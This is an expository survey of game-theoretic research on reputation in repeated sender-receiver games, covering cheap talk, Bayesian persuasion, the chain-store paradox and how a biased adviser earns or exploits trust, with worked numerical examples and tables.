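# Reputation in Repeated Sender-Receiver Games Without Commitment

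## Why a biased expert is not believed, and what commitment would change

A sender-receiver game is a model of advice. The sender knows the state, which is some fact that bears on a decision, and sends the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. If the two want the same thing, the sender can tell the truth. Most of the theory deals with senders who would often gain from misleading the receiver, such as a salesperson on commission, a lawyer who wants a favorable ruling, or a broker who earns a fee on every trade.

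Reputation matters when the same sender gives advice repeatedly. Receivers who can look up how earlier advice turned out may stop listening to a sender who misled others, so a sender who wants future receivers to listen has some reason to be honest. Economists have studied since the early 1980s how strong that reason is and whether it can substitute for a binding promise. Their answers vary a good deal with the setting, but all of them start from what happens when sender and receiver meet only once.

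### The seller and the buyer

In *Persuasion for the Long Run*, Best and Quigley (2017) consider an online seller who offers an item at a fixed price of 2. The item is worth 3 to the buyer if its quality is high and 1 if it is low, so she gains 1 or loses 1 by buying. Both know that one item in three is high quality, but only the seller sees the quality of this item. He earns 1 from any sale and 0 otherwise.

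A buyer with no further information has a one-in-three chance of gaining 1 from a purchase and a two-in-three chance of losing 1. Her expected loss is 1/3, so she does not buy. She would buy only if she thought high quality was at least as likely as low.

Before the buyer decides, the seller can say "buy" or "don't buy". His messages are cheap talk because they don't directly affect his payoff, they bind no one, and she cannot verify them before deciding.

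How far "buy" should move her belief depends on how the seller uses the word. Suppose he says it for every good item and for a fraction x of the bad ones. Out of 300 items, he recommends the 100 good ones and 200x of the bad ones, so the share of good items among those he recommends is

100 / (100 + 200x) = 1 / (1 + 2x).

If x is 0, a buyer who hears "buy" is certain that quality is high. If x is 1/2, he believes quality is high with probability 1/2. If x is 1, the probability is 1/3, the same as before he heard the recommendation. These probabilities follow from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

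The rule implies that the buyer's beliefs after each possible message, weighted by how often the seller sends that message, average to the 1/3 she started with. So the seller can make her more optimistic with one message only if another makes her less optimistic.

### Why talk fails in a single meeting

In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own behavior. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, define this for cheap talk with three conditions. The receiver's beliefs must follow by Bayes' rule from the sender's actual strategy, her action must be the best one given those beliefs, and the sender must have no better message to send given how the receiver will respond.

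If the buyer trusted the seller's advice, a seller with a bad item would lie, because he would earn 1 by saying "buy" and 0 by saying "don't buy".

A more complicated code does not help the seller either. Suppose two messages led to a sale with different probabilities. The seller cares only about the sale, so he would send the more effective one whatever the quality. Every message he uses must therefore produce a sale with the same probability. If that probability were above zero, the buyer would need a belief of at least 1/2 after every message, and such beliefs cannot average to the prior of 1/3. So the probability of a sale is zero, and so is the seller's payoff from cheap talk. Lipnowski and Ravid prove a general version of the equal-probability step, showing that a sender who cares only about the receiver's action must earn the same from every message he sends in equilibrium.

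The outcome is also bad for the seller. One item in three would have made both parties better off, but it goes unsold because he cannot credibly identify it.

The simplest equilibrium here is babbling, in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Sobel (2007) points out in his lecture notes *Cheap Talk* that a babbling equilibrium always exists, typically alongside others. If the buyer ignores the seller's messages, the seller has no reason to make them informative, and the buyer is then right to ignore them. The seller example has other equilibria, since a seller who never makes a sale is indifferent about what he says and might reveal a little information. But this information never changes the buyer's decision, and Best and Quigley treat all these equilibria as equivalent to babbling in payoffs.

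A biased expert can still convey some information. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, the founding paper on cheap talk, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a sender who knows a number and whose preferred action differs from the receiver's. In equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possible numbers into intervals and reports only which interval contains the true one. The borders lie where the sender would be indifferent between the two neighboring reports. Under some further assumptions, and if the players settle on the equilibrium with the most intervals, the receiver does better when the two sides' preferences are closer.

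A sender whose preferences don't depend on the facts can sometimes still give credible advice. Lipnowski and Ravid describe a think tank advising a lawmaker on two reforms, exactly one of which is good, each with probability 1/2. The think tank earns 2 if the lawmaker passes reform 2, 1 if he passes reform 1 and 0 if he does nothing. He passes a reform only if he is at least 75% sure it is good. Full honesty can't last, because if the lawmaker trusted the advice, the think tank would always name reform 2. But if the think tank names reform 2 whenever that reform is good and one time in three when it is not, the lawmaker is exactly 75% sure on hearing "2". He is then indifferent between passing reform 2 and doing nothing, so he can pass it half the time. Making its preferred message less informative in this way keeps the think tank credible, because both messages now earn it 1 on average and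 it has no reason to depart from the pattern.

The seller cannot do the same. The think tank still earns something when it names its less favored reform, but a seller who says "don't buy" earns nothing, so he will always prefer any message that sells better.

### What a binding rule would earn

Suppose the seller could commit, before seeing the item, to a rule for turning its quality into a message, and suppose buyers knew the rule. He could then choose an honest rule, under which he would sell only the good items and get a payoff of 1/3.

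He can do better. A buyer who hears an honest "buy" is certain of high quality, though even odds would have been enough for her. The seller can use up this surplus trust by mixing in bad items. From the formula above, her belief stays at 1/2 or higher as long as x is no more than 1/2. So he recommends every good item and, on the toss of a coin, half the bad ones, and he sells with probability 1/3 + (1/2 × 2/3) = 2/3. No rule earns more. Each sale needs a belief of at least 1/2, and beliefs average to 1/3, so sales cannot happen more than two-thirds of the time. (The buyer is indifferent at exactly 1/2, and the usual convention is that she then does what the sender wants. If that seems too generous, let him recommend 49% of the bad items.)

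| | Share of bad items he recommends | Buyer's belief after "buy" | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk (babbling) | all | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Full honesty | none | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Best binding rule | half | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |

Honesty and the seller's best binding rule create the same total gain of 2/3. The buyer gets half of this gain under honesty, but the seller gets all of it under the binding rule.

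The problem in which a sender picks a rule and commits to it is called Bayesian persuasion, after Kamenica and Gentzkow's (2011) paper of that name. In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. 30% of defendants are guilty. Without commitment, the judge always acquits. If the prosecutor commits to a fully revealing investigation, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor's best investigation always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and does so with probability 3/7 when he is innocent. This raises the conviction rate to 60%, even though the judge knows how many defendants are guilty and how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

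Rayo and Segal (2010) independently reached a similar idea in *Optimal Information Disclosure*, which considers senders such as advertising platforms and rating agencies. The sender typically does best by pooling "baits", which are valuable to the receiver but not very profitable for the sender, with "switches", which are profitable but less valuable to the receiver. On an advertising platform, a user who cannot tell the two apart clicks on both.

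Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, prove that with finitely many states and actions, and outside knife-edge cases, commitment benefits a sender exactly when his best rule involves randomization, as the seller's coin toss does. To see why commitment doesn't help without randomization, suppose the best rule always sends the same message in the same state. The receiver then normally has a strict preference for the action she takes, so the sender could occasionally send a different message without changing her response. If he were tempted to do that in any state, a rule that did it occasionally would earn more, and the original rule would not have been the best one. So he is not tempted, and the same rule would work as cheap talk. The seller's rule, however, already recommends bad items as often as it can without changing the buyer's response, and he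 is still tempted to recommend more. When the coin comes up "don't buy" for a bad item, he would earn 1 by saying "buy" instead, and only the commitment stops him.

Game theorists call the 2/3 the commitment payoff, or the Stackelberg payoff. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other way of arranging the communication, with or without commitment, gives the sender more in a single encounter. Commitment is therefore worth 2/3 to this seller, who gets 0 without it.

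### What could stand in for commitment

Some senders can bind themselves. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite prosecutors, whom US law requires to disclose material evidence that favors the accused, and drug trials, whose designs researchers must register in advance. An online seller has no comparable way to commit, but he may have future sales at stake.

Suppose the seller meets a new buyer each period, and the quality of each item is drawn anew. The seller is a long-run player who cares about all his sales. Each buyer is a short-run receiver who comes once, sees some record of the past, and does what is best for herself that day. The seller cannot reward or punish her later, so he can influence her only by changing what she believes about the item on offer.

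He also has to weigh sales now against sales later. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one sale next period; a sale the period after is worth δ², and so on. An income of 1/3 per period, starting next period, is therefore worth (1/3) × δ/(1 − δ) today. That equals three immediate sales for a patient seller with δ = 0.9, but only a third of one if δ = 0.5. To compare such streams with the payoffs from a single meeting, economists multiply the discounted total by 1 − δ, as *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) does. The result is an average per period, so a seller who earns 1/3 in every period has a discounted average payoff of 1/3 whatever his patience.

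The threat of being ignored is one possible substitute for commitment. In Best and Quigley's words, "The cost of being caught lying today is being ignored tomorrow." Babbling is always an equilibrium of a single meeting, so buyers who stop listening after a lie are not acting against their own interest, since they expect the seller's messages to be uninformative and the messages are. The seller must then weigh the sale he could win by lying against the sales he would lose while buyers ignore him. How much this deters him depends on monitoring, meaning what later buyers learn about past items and messages.

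Uncertainty about the seller's type can also make him credible. A type is a lasting private trait, and buyers may think there is some chance that this seller always tells the truth, even when lying would earn him more. A strategic seller, who lies when it is profitable, can then imitate the honest type. His reputation is the probability buyers assign to his being honest, and a lie hurts him because it reveals that he is strategic.

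The first papers on the persuasion model already treated reputation as a possible source of commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow wrote that organizations often commit to procedures for gathering information either by contract or "informally through reputation". Rayo and Segal (2009), in a draft, described their sender as a long-run player facing a sequence of short-run receivers. Citing a 1989 theorem by Fudenberg and Levine, they argued that a patient sender could build a reputation for playing its commitment strategy if receivers learn enough about past play.

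In *Marginal Reputation*, Luo and Wolitzky (2025) report that the commitment assumption has been controversial ever since these papers introduced it, and they explain why appealing to reputation does not settle the controversy. The sender needs a reputation for saying the right thing in the right circumstances, but receivers may see only the messages. Under the best binding rule, the seller recommends two-thirds of his items. A seller who recommends two-thirds of them at random leaves the same record, and so does one who recommends every bad item and none of the good ones. Buyers would want to follow only the seller who uses the binding rule, but they cannot tell from past messages, however many they see, which seller they are facing.

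Showing buyers the true quality of past items would eventually expose the other two sellers, but it would not fully solve the problem. Under the best rule, the seller flips a coin for each bad item and so recommends half of them. A buyer who learns that one recommended item was bad therefore cannot tell whether the seller followed the coin or ignored it.

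## The chain store: how a small doubt creates a reputation

The formal theory of reputation began with threats, and economists later applied it to advice. In 1978 the game theorist Reinhard Selten described a chain store with branches in many towns, where a local competitor may open in each town in turn. He showed that if everyone is rational, and everyone knows this, the chain never starts a price war, however many towns there are. Economists call this the chain-store paradox because common sense suggests that the chain should fight the first few competitors, even at a loss, so that the others stay away. Later work on advice took much of its method from the models that resolved the paradox.

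### Why the threat fails in every market

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, write the payoffs in each town as follows.

| | Entrant's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | a |
| Entrant comes in, incumbent accommodates | b | 0 |
| Entrant comes in, incumbent fights | b − 1 | −1 |

Assume a > 1 and 0 < b < 1. The examples below use a = 2 and b = 1/2, so an entrant gains 1/2 if the incumbent accommodates and loses 1/2 if the incumbent fights.

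With a single market, an incumbent facing an entrant gets 0 from accommodating and −1 from fighting, so it accommodates. The entrant foresees this and enters. The game has another Nash equilibrium, in which the entrant stays out because it expects a fight. But the threat to fight is not credible, since the incumbent would prefer to accommodate if the entrant came in anyway.

Now suppose there are many markets, and each entrant sees what happened in the earlier ones. In the last market the incumbent has no later entrants to deter, so it accommodates. In the market before that, a fight would cost 1 and could not change what happens in the last market, so the incumbent accommodates there too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier market, so the incumbent accommodates in all of them.

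The conclusion is hard to believe when the series is long. In the lecture slides *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, Wolitzky (2024) asks what entrant 101 should do if the incumbent has fought all 100 previous entrants. Backward induction implies that the entrant should still expect accommodation, even though that prediction has been wrong 100 times in a row.

An online seller with a known last customer has the same problem. If buyers are sure of his motives, the last one ignores him whatever he said before. He then gains nothing by being honest with the second-to-last buyer, so she ignores him too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier buyer back to the first.

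### What a one percent doubt does

Kreps and Wilson changed one assumption by having entrants think there is a small chance that the incumbent is "strong", meaning it prefers fighting to accommodating. A "weak" incumbent has the payoffs in the table. The incumbent's reputation is the probability entrants assign to its being strong.

A strong incumbent fights every entrant, so accommodating even once proves that the incumbent is weak. From then on Selten's argument applies, and the incumbent earns nothing more. An entrant enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is below b, which is 1/2 here.

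The solution starts with the last market. A weak incumbent accommodates there, so the entrant stays out only if the incumbent's reputation is above 1/2.

Suppose two markets are left and the incumbent's reputation is p, which is below 1/2. If a weak incumbent always fought, the last entrant would learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway, so the incumbent would gain nothing by fighting. If a weak incumbent never fought, a fight would prove that the incumbent was strong and would keep the last entrant out. A weak incumbent would then want to fight, since it would gain more in the last market than the 1 it lost by fighting. So in equilibrium it must randomize, fighting just often enough that a fight raises its reputation to exactly 1/2. After a fight, the last entrant is then indifferent and stays out with probability 1/a. This makes the weak incumbent indifferent too, because fighting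 loses it 1 and gains it a with probability 1/a.

By Bayes' rule, the reputation after a fight equals the old reputation, p, divided by the overall probability of a fight. For the reputation to rise to 1/2, that probability must be 2p. The entrant with two markets left therefore stays out if 2p is above 1/2, or equivalently if p is above 1/4. Repeating the calculation gives a threshold of 1/8 with three markets left, 1/16 with four, and in general bⁿ with n.

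A reputation of 1% lies between 1/128 and 1/64, the thresholds for seven and six markets. So every entrant stays out while seven or more markets remain, and the first one enters when six remain. The overall chance of a fight is then 32%, because a fight must raise the reputation from 1% to 1/32. Nearly all of this chance comes from the weak incumbent, which fights about 31% of the time. If the incumbent fights, the next entrant is indifferent and stays out half the time. If the incumbent accommodates, all the remaining entrants enter. Experimenters have since looked for this pattern in the laboratory.

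In a series of 100 markets, a weak incumbent therefore keeps the first 94 to itself and earns 188 from them, plus an expected 0 from the last six. In Selten's version it earns 0 overall. Reducing the doubt changes surprisingly little. If entrants put the chance of a strong incumbent at one in a thousand, the first entry comes when nine markets remain. But if they put it at exactly zero, no entrant is deterred.

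The incumbent can get this result without fighting anyone. Its reputation stays at 1% for 94 markets because nobody enters, so nobody learns anything. Entrants stay out because they can work out that even a weak incumbent would probably fight to avoid revealing that it is weak, and would certainly fight with eight or more markets left.

The incumbent must also care enough about later markets. In the version where it discounts future payoffs, Kreps and Wilson find that a weak incumbent gives in at the first entry if its discount factor is below 1/(a + 1), which is 1/3 in the example. Below that level, even endless monopoly profits starting next period would not make up for the loss from one fight.

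They also acknowledge that they made reputation fragile, since one accommodation destroys it for good, and that this fragility seems to be part of what makes it powerful. The equilibrium is unique only if beliefs are "plausible", meaning that a fight never makes entrants think the incumbent is less likely to be strong. Without that restriction, the game has other equilibria, including one in which even a strong incumbent accommodates because entrants would read a fight as a sign of weakness.

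### Other doubts that work, and some that don't

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, independently reached the same resolution. Their incumbent always finds fighting costly, but entrants think it might be following a simple rule, such as fighting everyone, instead of calculating. Milgrom and Roberts give several reasons for this suspicion. For instance, the firm may be playing a larger game that entrants cannot see, or it may make decisions by committee, and committees need not maximize anything.

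In one of their calculations, an entrant earns 1 if it enters unopposed, 0 if the incumbent fights, and at least 0.75 if it goes elsewhere, so it enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is below 1/4. Each fight then at least quadruples the probability that the incumbent follows the always-fight rule. A probability cannot exceed 1, so this can happen only a few times. An incumbent that fights everyone will face at most 4 entrants if the initial probability is one in a thousand, 9 if it is one in a million, and 14 if it is one in a billion.

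An incumbent can deter even an entrant that knows its motives. Milgrom and Roberts describe an incumbent that loses 0.2 by fighting and faces two entrants in turn. The first entrant knows that the incumbent would prefer to share the market, but the incumbent isn't sure whether the second one knows. If the incumbent accommodates the first entrant, the second is certain to enter. If it fights, the second entrant has an even chance of remaining in doubt and staying out, which is worth 1 to the incumbent. Fighting therefore earns 0.3 on average, so the first entrant stays out. Selten's argument requires common knowledge, which means that everyone must know the incumbent's motives, know that everyone else knows them, and so on without end.

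The four economists then applied the idea to cooperation in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982). In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If they play a known number of rounds, backward induction again predicts defection throughout. In the paper's model, one player, Col, believes there is a small chance q that the other, Row, can only play tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies Col's previous move.

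An ordinary Row who defects without provocation reveals that he is not a tit-for-tat player, and both players defect from then on, so he gains at most one round's temptation payoff. If he keeps imitating tit-for-tat, Col has a reason to cooperate, because cooperation with a real tit-for-tat player would pay off in every remaining round. This reason is stronger when more rounds remain, even if q is small. Suppose cooperation pays each player 1 per round and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets t and the other player loses s. Row is then certain to imitate tit-for-tat as long as more than (2t + 4s + 2q)/q rounds remain. With t = 1.5, s = 0.5 and q = 1%, that is 502 rounds. Kreps and colleagues point out that this bound is loose, but it does not grow with the length of the game, so in a game of 100,000 rounds Row imitates tit-for-tat in nearly every round.

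Other small doubts have much less effect. If the only doubt is Col's about Row's payoffs within a single round, both players defect in every round. If each player is unsure whether the other enjoys mutual cooperation, they may cooperate for a long time, but not in every equilibrium.

### A limit on disbelief

All these papers depended on working out what players do in equilibrium, which becomes very difficult when opponents consider many types possible. Levine and Fudenberg (1989) avoided this problem in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* by asking only what a long-run player could be sure of earning by imitating a commitment type. The player must earn at least that much in any equilibrium, since otherwise it would imitate that type.

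Wolitzky's slides give a short proof. A long-run player faces an endless series of short-run opponents, who assign probability μ to the type that always takes a particular action. Suppose the player takes this action every time. Whenever an opponent expected the action with probability q or less, seeing it multiplies the player's reputation by at least 1/q. In all other periods the reputation stays the same or rises. After K such surprises it is at least μ/q^K, and since it cannot exceed 1,

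K ≤ ln μ / ln q.

In the chain-store example, an entrant comes in only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most 1/2, so q is 1/2. With μ = 1%, the formula gives 6.6. An incumbent that fights everyone therefore meets at most six entrants, ever. At worst they are the first six, in which case the incumbent loses 1 in each of six periods and earns a in every period after that. With discount factor δ, its average payoff per period is at least

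(1 − δ^K) × (−1) + δ^K × a.

In other games, the player's worst possible payoff replaces −1 and its commitment payoff replaces a. The table shows the guarantee for a = 2.

| Initial chance that the incumbent always fights | Most entrants it must fight | Guarantee, δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 1.19 | 1.91 | 1.99 |
| 1% | 6 | 0.59 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| One in a million | 19 | 0 | 1.48 | 1.94 |

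(The 0 is what the incumbent can get by never fighting. Nineteen fights would cost a player with δ = 0.9 more than they bring in.)

As δ approaches 1, the guarantee approaches the commitment payoff. This is a strong result, because repeated games between patient players usually have a huge range of equilibria, good and bad. The result also holds when opponents think any number of other types are possible.

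The theorem concerns payoffs and constrains behavior only loosely. The long-run player need not imitate the commitment type in equilibrium, since another strategy may give an even higher payoff. Opponents only have to expect the commitment type's action next time, even if they are not convinced that they are facing that type.

The argument requires opponents with short horizons. Wolitzky explains that a long-run opponent may hesitate to respond well to the player's usual action because it fears that doing so will prompt the player to start punishing it. A buyer who comes only once doesn't have this worry. If both sides have reputations to protect, the result can be a war of attrition, which Kreps and Wilson analyze as a game of chicken between one incumbent and one persistent entrant.

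### From actions to messages

The 1989 theorem applies when opponents see exactly what a player did and the player wants to commit to a single fixed action. Advice fits neither condition well. A sender's strategy is a rule for what to report in each state, but on any one day receivers see at most the report it produced in that day's state. The best rule may also be random, like the seller's coin toss over bad items. Levine and Fudenberg already noted that their result needs modification when opponents cannot tell some of the player's strategies apart.

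*Maintaining a Reputation When Strategies Are Imperfectly Observed* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1992) extended the theory to noisy signals and random strategies. With noise, a player who always follows the commitment strategy will still sometimes look bad and lose reputation, so the paper replaced the simple count of surprises with a probabilistic one. With high probability, such a player's opponents will badly mispredict the signals in only a limited number of periods, and that limit does not depend on the discount factor.

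But opponents who predict the signals correctly may still misjudge the player's strategy, because two different strategies can produce the same signals. They may respond as if the player were following any strategy that would produce nearly the same signals, so the player is guaranteed only its payoff from the worst of these responses. If the signals do distinguish the player's strategies, then outside special cases a very patient player earns almost exactly its commitment payoff.

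The seller's gain from reputation depends on what buyers observe and which types they consider possible. Suppose buyers see the quality of every past item and what the seller said about it, and they give some probability to a type that is always honest. A patient seller can then earn close to 1/3 per period by imitating that type. If buyers also give some probability to a type that recommends every good item and 49% of the bad ones, he can imitate that type instead and earn about 0.66, nearly the commitment payoff of 2/3. But if buyers see only past messages, the same imitation may earn him nothing, because they cannot tell his record from that of a seller who recommends at random.

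The guarantee also applies to payoffs measured from the start of the game, when a patient player's early gains still count for a lot. Wolitzky reports a less favorable long-run result from Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004). Under noisy monitoring and some further conditions, opponents eventually learn that a strategic player is not a commitment type. After a long run of good behavior, opponents attribute a bad signal to bad luck, so the player can cheat occasionally with little harm to its reputation. Over time, these lapses reveal that the player is strategic. A reputation can last if there is a small, constant chance in every period that a new type replaces the player's current one.

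### Short memories and doubtful records

The counting argument assumes that each opponent can see the whole history, but real buyers often see much less. eBay, for example, has shown how many positive and negative ratings a seller received in the last six months, without their exact timing. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2023) studies customers who see only how often a seller chose each action in the last K periods and don't know how long he has been in business. In the main example, the seller chooses high or low effort. High effort lowers his payoff, but by less when the customer trusts him.

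With such a short record, belief in the commitment type cannot build up over time, so Pei instead shows that it is never optimal for the seller to spoil a clean record and later restore it. Effort costs the seller more when customers distrust him, so if he were willing to work to restore his record then, he would have had even more reason to keep working while they trusted him. He therefore shirks with a clean record in at most one period of the game. Customers who see a clean record can then be nearly certain of high effort, and a patient seller earns at least his commitment payoff in every equilibrium, even if customers remember only one period.

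A longer memory can hurt customers. Suppose customers see the last K periods and the seller shirks once every K periods. A customer who sees one lapse knows that he is not the commitment type, but she expects him to shirk today with probability of only about 1/K. If K is large, she trusts him anyway, so the lapse goes unpunished. Pei finds that customers come close to their best possible outcome in every equilibrium only if K is below some cutoff.

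This result doesn't carry over directly to dishonest advice, where the temptation is reversed. A lie earns the seller a sale only if the buyer trusts him, so he gains most from lying when he is most trusted. Wolitzky describes a model by Liu and Skrzypacz with this feature and limited records, in which trust builds up gradually, the long-run player exploits it as soon as the record is clean, and the cycle repeats. According to Pei, their guarantee of the commitment payoff requires a sufficiently long memory and covers only stationary equilibria.

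Opponents may also see a full record and not know how to interpret it. Deb and Ishii (2025), in *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring*, consider a firm that invests in green products and earns eco-labels. Consumers know that some labels are strict and others are fake, but they can't tell which kind the firm has. Suppose a strict certifier approves 60% of truly green products, and a lax one approves 60% of ordinary products. A long record with labels on 60% of products then fits both an honest firm with a strict certifier and a dishonest firm with a lax one. Deb and Ishii show that the standard result can fail in such settings. Even if consumers think the firm might be a type that always invests, a patient firm can earn far less than its commitment payoff in some equilibria.

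They also find a remedy, provided the firm has a rich enough set of actions. Consumers must give some probability to types that keep alternating between actions that reveal how trustworthy the labels are and actions that benefit the firm once consumers know this. A single long phase of revealing actions at the start is generally not enough. If consumers allow for the alternating types, a sufficiently patient firm again secures close to its commitment payoff, whatever other types they consider possible.

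### Does the result depend on the assumed types?

Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could get almost any prediction out of a long game by choosing the right small doubt. The main task would then be choosing the doubt, and, they wrote, "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this." Fudenberg and Maskin confirmed much of this suspicion in 1986. According to Wolitzky's summary, their theorem covers long but finite games between long-run players. For any feasible payoffs that give every player more than some equilibrium of the single game does, there is a type for each player that, even with a tiny probability, supports an equilibrium with roughly those payoffs.

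Wolitzky's answer is that such examples use types built for the purpose, and that a patient player facing short-run opponents doesn't need them. Opponents can consider any other types possible, as long as they give positive probability to the type the player would most want to imitate. That probability can be very small, because it enters the bound only through its logarithm. In the table above, cutting it from 1% to one in a million raises the number of fights from 6 to 19. For any fixed discount factor, though, the guarantee disappears as this probability approaches zero.

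This answer is convincing for the chain store, because rivals would naturally worry that a firm might fight every rival. It is less convincing for advice. To earn close to 2/3, the seller needs buyers to suspect that he might be someone who habitually lies about just under half of his bad items, chosen at random. Buyers seem much more likely to wonder whether he is simply honest, and imitating an honest seller guarantees him only about 1/3. When Sobel first applied these ideas to advice in 1985, he used a simple doubt of this kind, in which the receiver does not know whether the sender is a friend or an enemy.

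## The false friend and the market commentator: honesty now, deception later

In Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), the adviser is either a friend, who shares the receiver's aims, or an enemy, who opposes them. He can prove his reliability only through his actions, so he becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable advice. In *Reputation Pays* (1987), which applies game theory to politics, Salonen and Wiberg summarize the outcome by saying that the enemy acts like a friend to get better opportunities later, and the partnership lasts "until someone cashes in".

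In Sobel's model, an enemy's lie is exposed once the truth comes out. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Bénabou and Laroque, 1992) extends the model to advisers with imperfect information, such as commentators who trade at prices they influence. When such an adviser is wrong, he may have lied or made an honest mistake. This ambiguity determines how often he can deceive people and how long his reputation lasts.

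### One lie and no second chance

A small example shows how the enemy reasons. In each period the state is 0 or 1, with equal probability. The adviser knows the state and reports it, truthfully or not. The receiver then picks a number between 0 and 1 and loses x times the squared distance between her number and the state, where x measures the stakes of the decision. Afterwards everyone learns the state. A friend always tells the truth and loses the same amount as the receiver, while an enemy gains whatever the receiver loses.

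Let p be the adviser's reputation, meaning the probability that he is a friend, and let y be the probability that an enemy lies. The chance that a report is true is then

q = 1 − (1 − p)y.

With squared losses, the receiver's best action is the expected value of the state, which is q if she hears "1" and 1 − q if she hears "0". Her loss is therefore x(1 − q)² after a true report and xq² after a false one. An enemy gains the difference, x(2q − 1), by lying instead of telling the truth, so he gains more from lying when she trusts him more.

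By Bayes' rule, a true report raises his reputation from p to p/q. A false report lowers it to zero, because a friend never lies and the adviser is never mistaken. From then on the receiver ignores him, chooses 1/2 and loses x/4 each time. He cannot win back her trust by promising to reform, even if they go on meeting for years. Their interests are exactly opposed, so any arrangement that left her better off than ignoring him would leave him worse off than being ignored.

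In the last period an enemy has no reputation to protect. If p is at least 1/2, he lies for certain and earns xp². If p is lower, he lies just often enough to make his reports worthless, and he earns x/4.

Now suppose p is 3/4 and there are two decisions, the first with stakes of 1 and the second with stakes of r. Lying at the first decision gains the enemy 2q − 1. Telling the truth lets him enter the second decision with a reputation of p/q instead of zero, which is worth r × [(p/q)² − 1/4].

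If he were certain to tell the truth the first time, q would be 1. A lie would then gain him 1, and his reputation would be worth 5r/16 at the second decision. So he always tells the truth the first time if r is at least 3.2. If he were certain to lie, q would be 3/4 and the lie would gain him only 1/2, but an unexpected true report would convince the receiver that he was a friend, which would be worth 3r/4. So he always lies the first time if r is at most 2/3. If r is between 2/3 and 3.2, he randomizes, lying with the probability that makes lying and telling the truth equally good for him.

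| Stakes of the second decision, relative to the first | Chance that an enemy lies the first time | Reputation after a true first report | Receiver's average loss per unit of stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 100% | 100% | 0.146 |
| Equal | 77% | 93% | 0.128 |
| Double | 33% | 82% | 0.130 |
| Four times | 0% | 75% | 0.150 |

The last column averages over friends and enemies. A receiver who ignored all advice would lose 0.25, so listening helps her in every row. But she does worst in the row where the first report is always true. There the enemy saves his lie for the decision that matters most, so she learns nothing about him from the first report. She does better when he is tempted to lie about a less important decision, because that lie would reveal him as an enemy.

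With equal stakes and no discounting, the enemy lies by the second decision at the latest, and having more than two decisions changes neither the 77% nor the 93%. He can deceive her only once. Whenever he does, the lie raises his payoff by at most 3/4 compared with being ignored, while each true report to a trusting receiver lowers it by up to 1/4. So he waits only if waiting leads to higher stakes or more trust. The weak incumbent in the chain-store game, by contrast, collects monopoly profits for as long as its reputation lasts.

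Most biased advisers are less hostile than this enemy. The seller with one good item in three also profits from honest advice, because buyers who trust him buy his good items. Suppose he will meet ten buyers and has a discount factor of 0.9. Each buyer learns the quality of all earlier items, and the first buyer thinks the seller is at least 50% likely to be someone who always tells the truth.

A strategic seller recommends any item to the last buyer, good or bad. She still follows his advice, because at those odds a recommended item is at least as likely to be good as bad. If he has a bad item with one more buyer to come, he lies, because a lie earns him 1 now and honesty earns him a certain sale next period, worth only 0.9. With two more buyers to come, honesty earns him 1.17, because he is sure to sell to the next buyer, and if her item is good, he keeps his reputation and sells to the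 last one too. He is therefore honest with the first eight buyers and lies about the first bad item after that. Here a longer future does produce more honesty, because the seller earns something along the way.

Salonen and Wiberg give a similar example of conduct in office. A board fills a post for each of five terms. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board, while a more able one is worth 1 if he follows the board's preferred policy and 0 if he follows the opposite one. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the more able candidate shares its views. It would not hire him for a single term, but with five terms to fill it hires him from the start. If he disagrees with the board, he still follows its policy for the first three terms, follows it with probability 1/2 in the fourth, and pursues his own policy in the fifth.

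### Starting small

If the size of the stakes determines when someone exploits their reputation, the parties may want to set the stakes accordingly. In *Starting small to communicate*, Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) ask how two people should divide a fixed total of stakes among a series of decisions. In their model the sender's motives are known and the receiver's are hidden. One of their examples is a manufacturer who recommends retail prices to a shop that may have different objectives.

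The state is again 0 or 1, and the sender wants the receiver's action to match it. An unbiased receiver chooses the expected state, while a biased one would like to choose the expected state plus an amount b. Once she does, the sender knows that she is biased and, if b is above 1/2, stops giving her useful information. She may therefore act as if she were unbiased so that he keeps informing her.

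The sender has his own reason to lie, which is to offset the receiver's bias. Suppose b = 1 and the state is 1. If he reports 1, an unbiased receiver chooses 1, as he wants, but a receiver who acts on her bias chooses 2. If he reports 0, the unbiased receiver chooses 0 and the one who acts on her bias chooses 1. The lie helps him if the receiver acts on her bias and hurts him equally if she doesn't, so he tells the truth only if the chance that she acts on it that period is at most 1/2. For other values of b, the limit is 1/(2b).

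The stakes must be set so that the biased receiver is willing to wait before showing her bias. Hiding it lowers her payoff by b² per unit of today's stakes. If she shows it, she loses the sender's information next period, which is worth 1/4 per unit of that period's stakes. The two losses are equal if the stakes are multiplied by 4b² each period. If b is above 1/2, the relationship starts small, and a larger bias means a smaller start and faster growth. If b is below 1/2, the stakes shrink over time.

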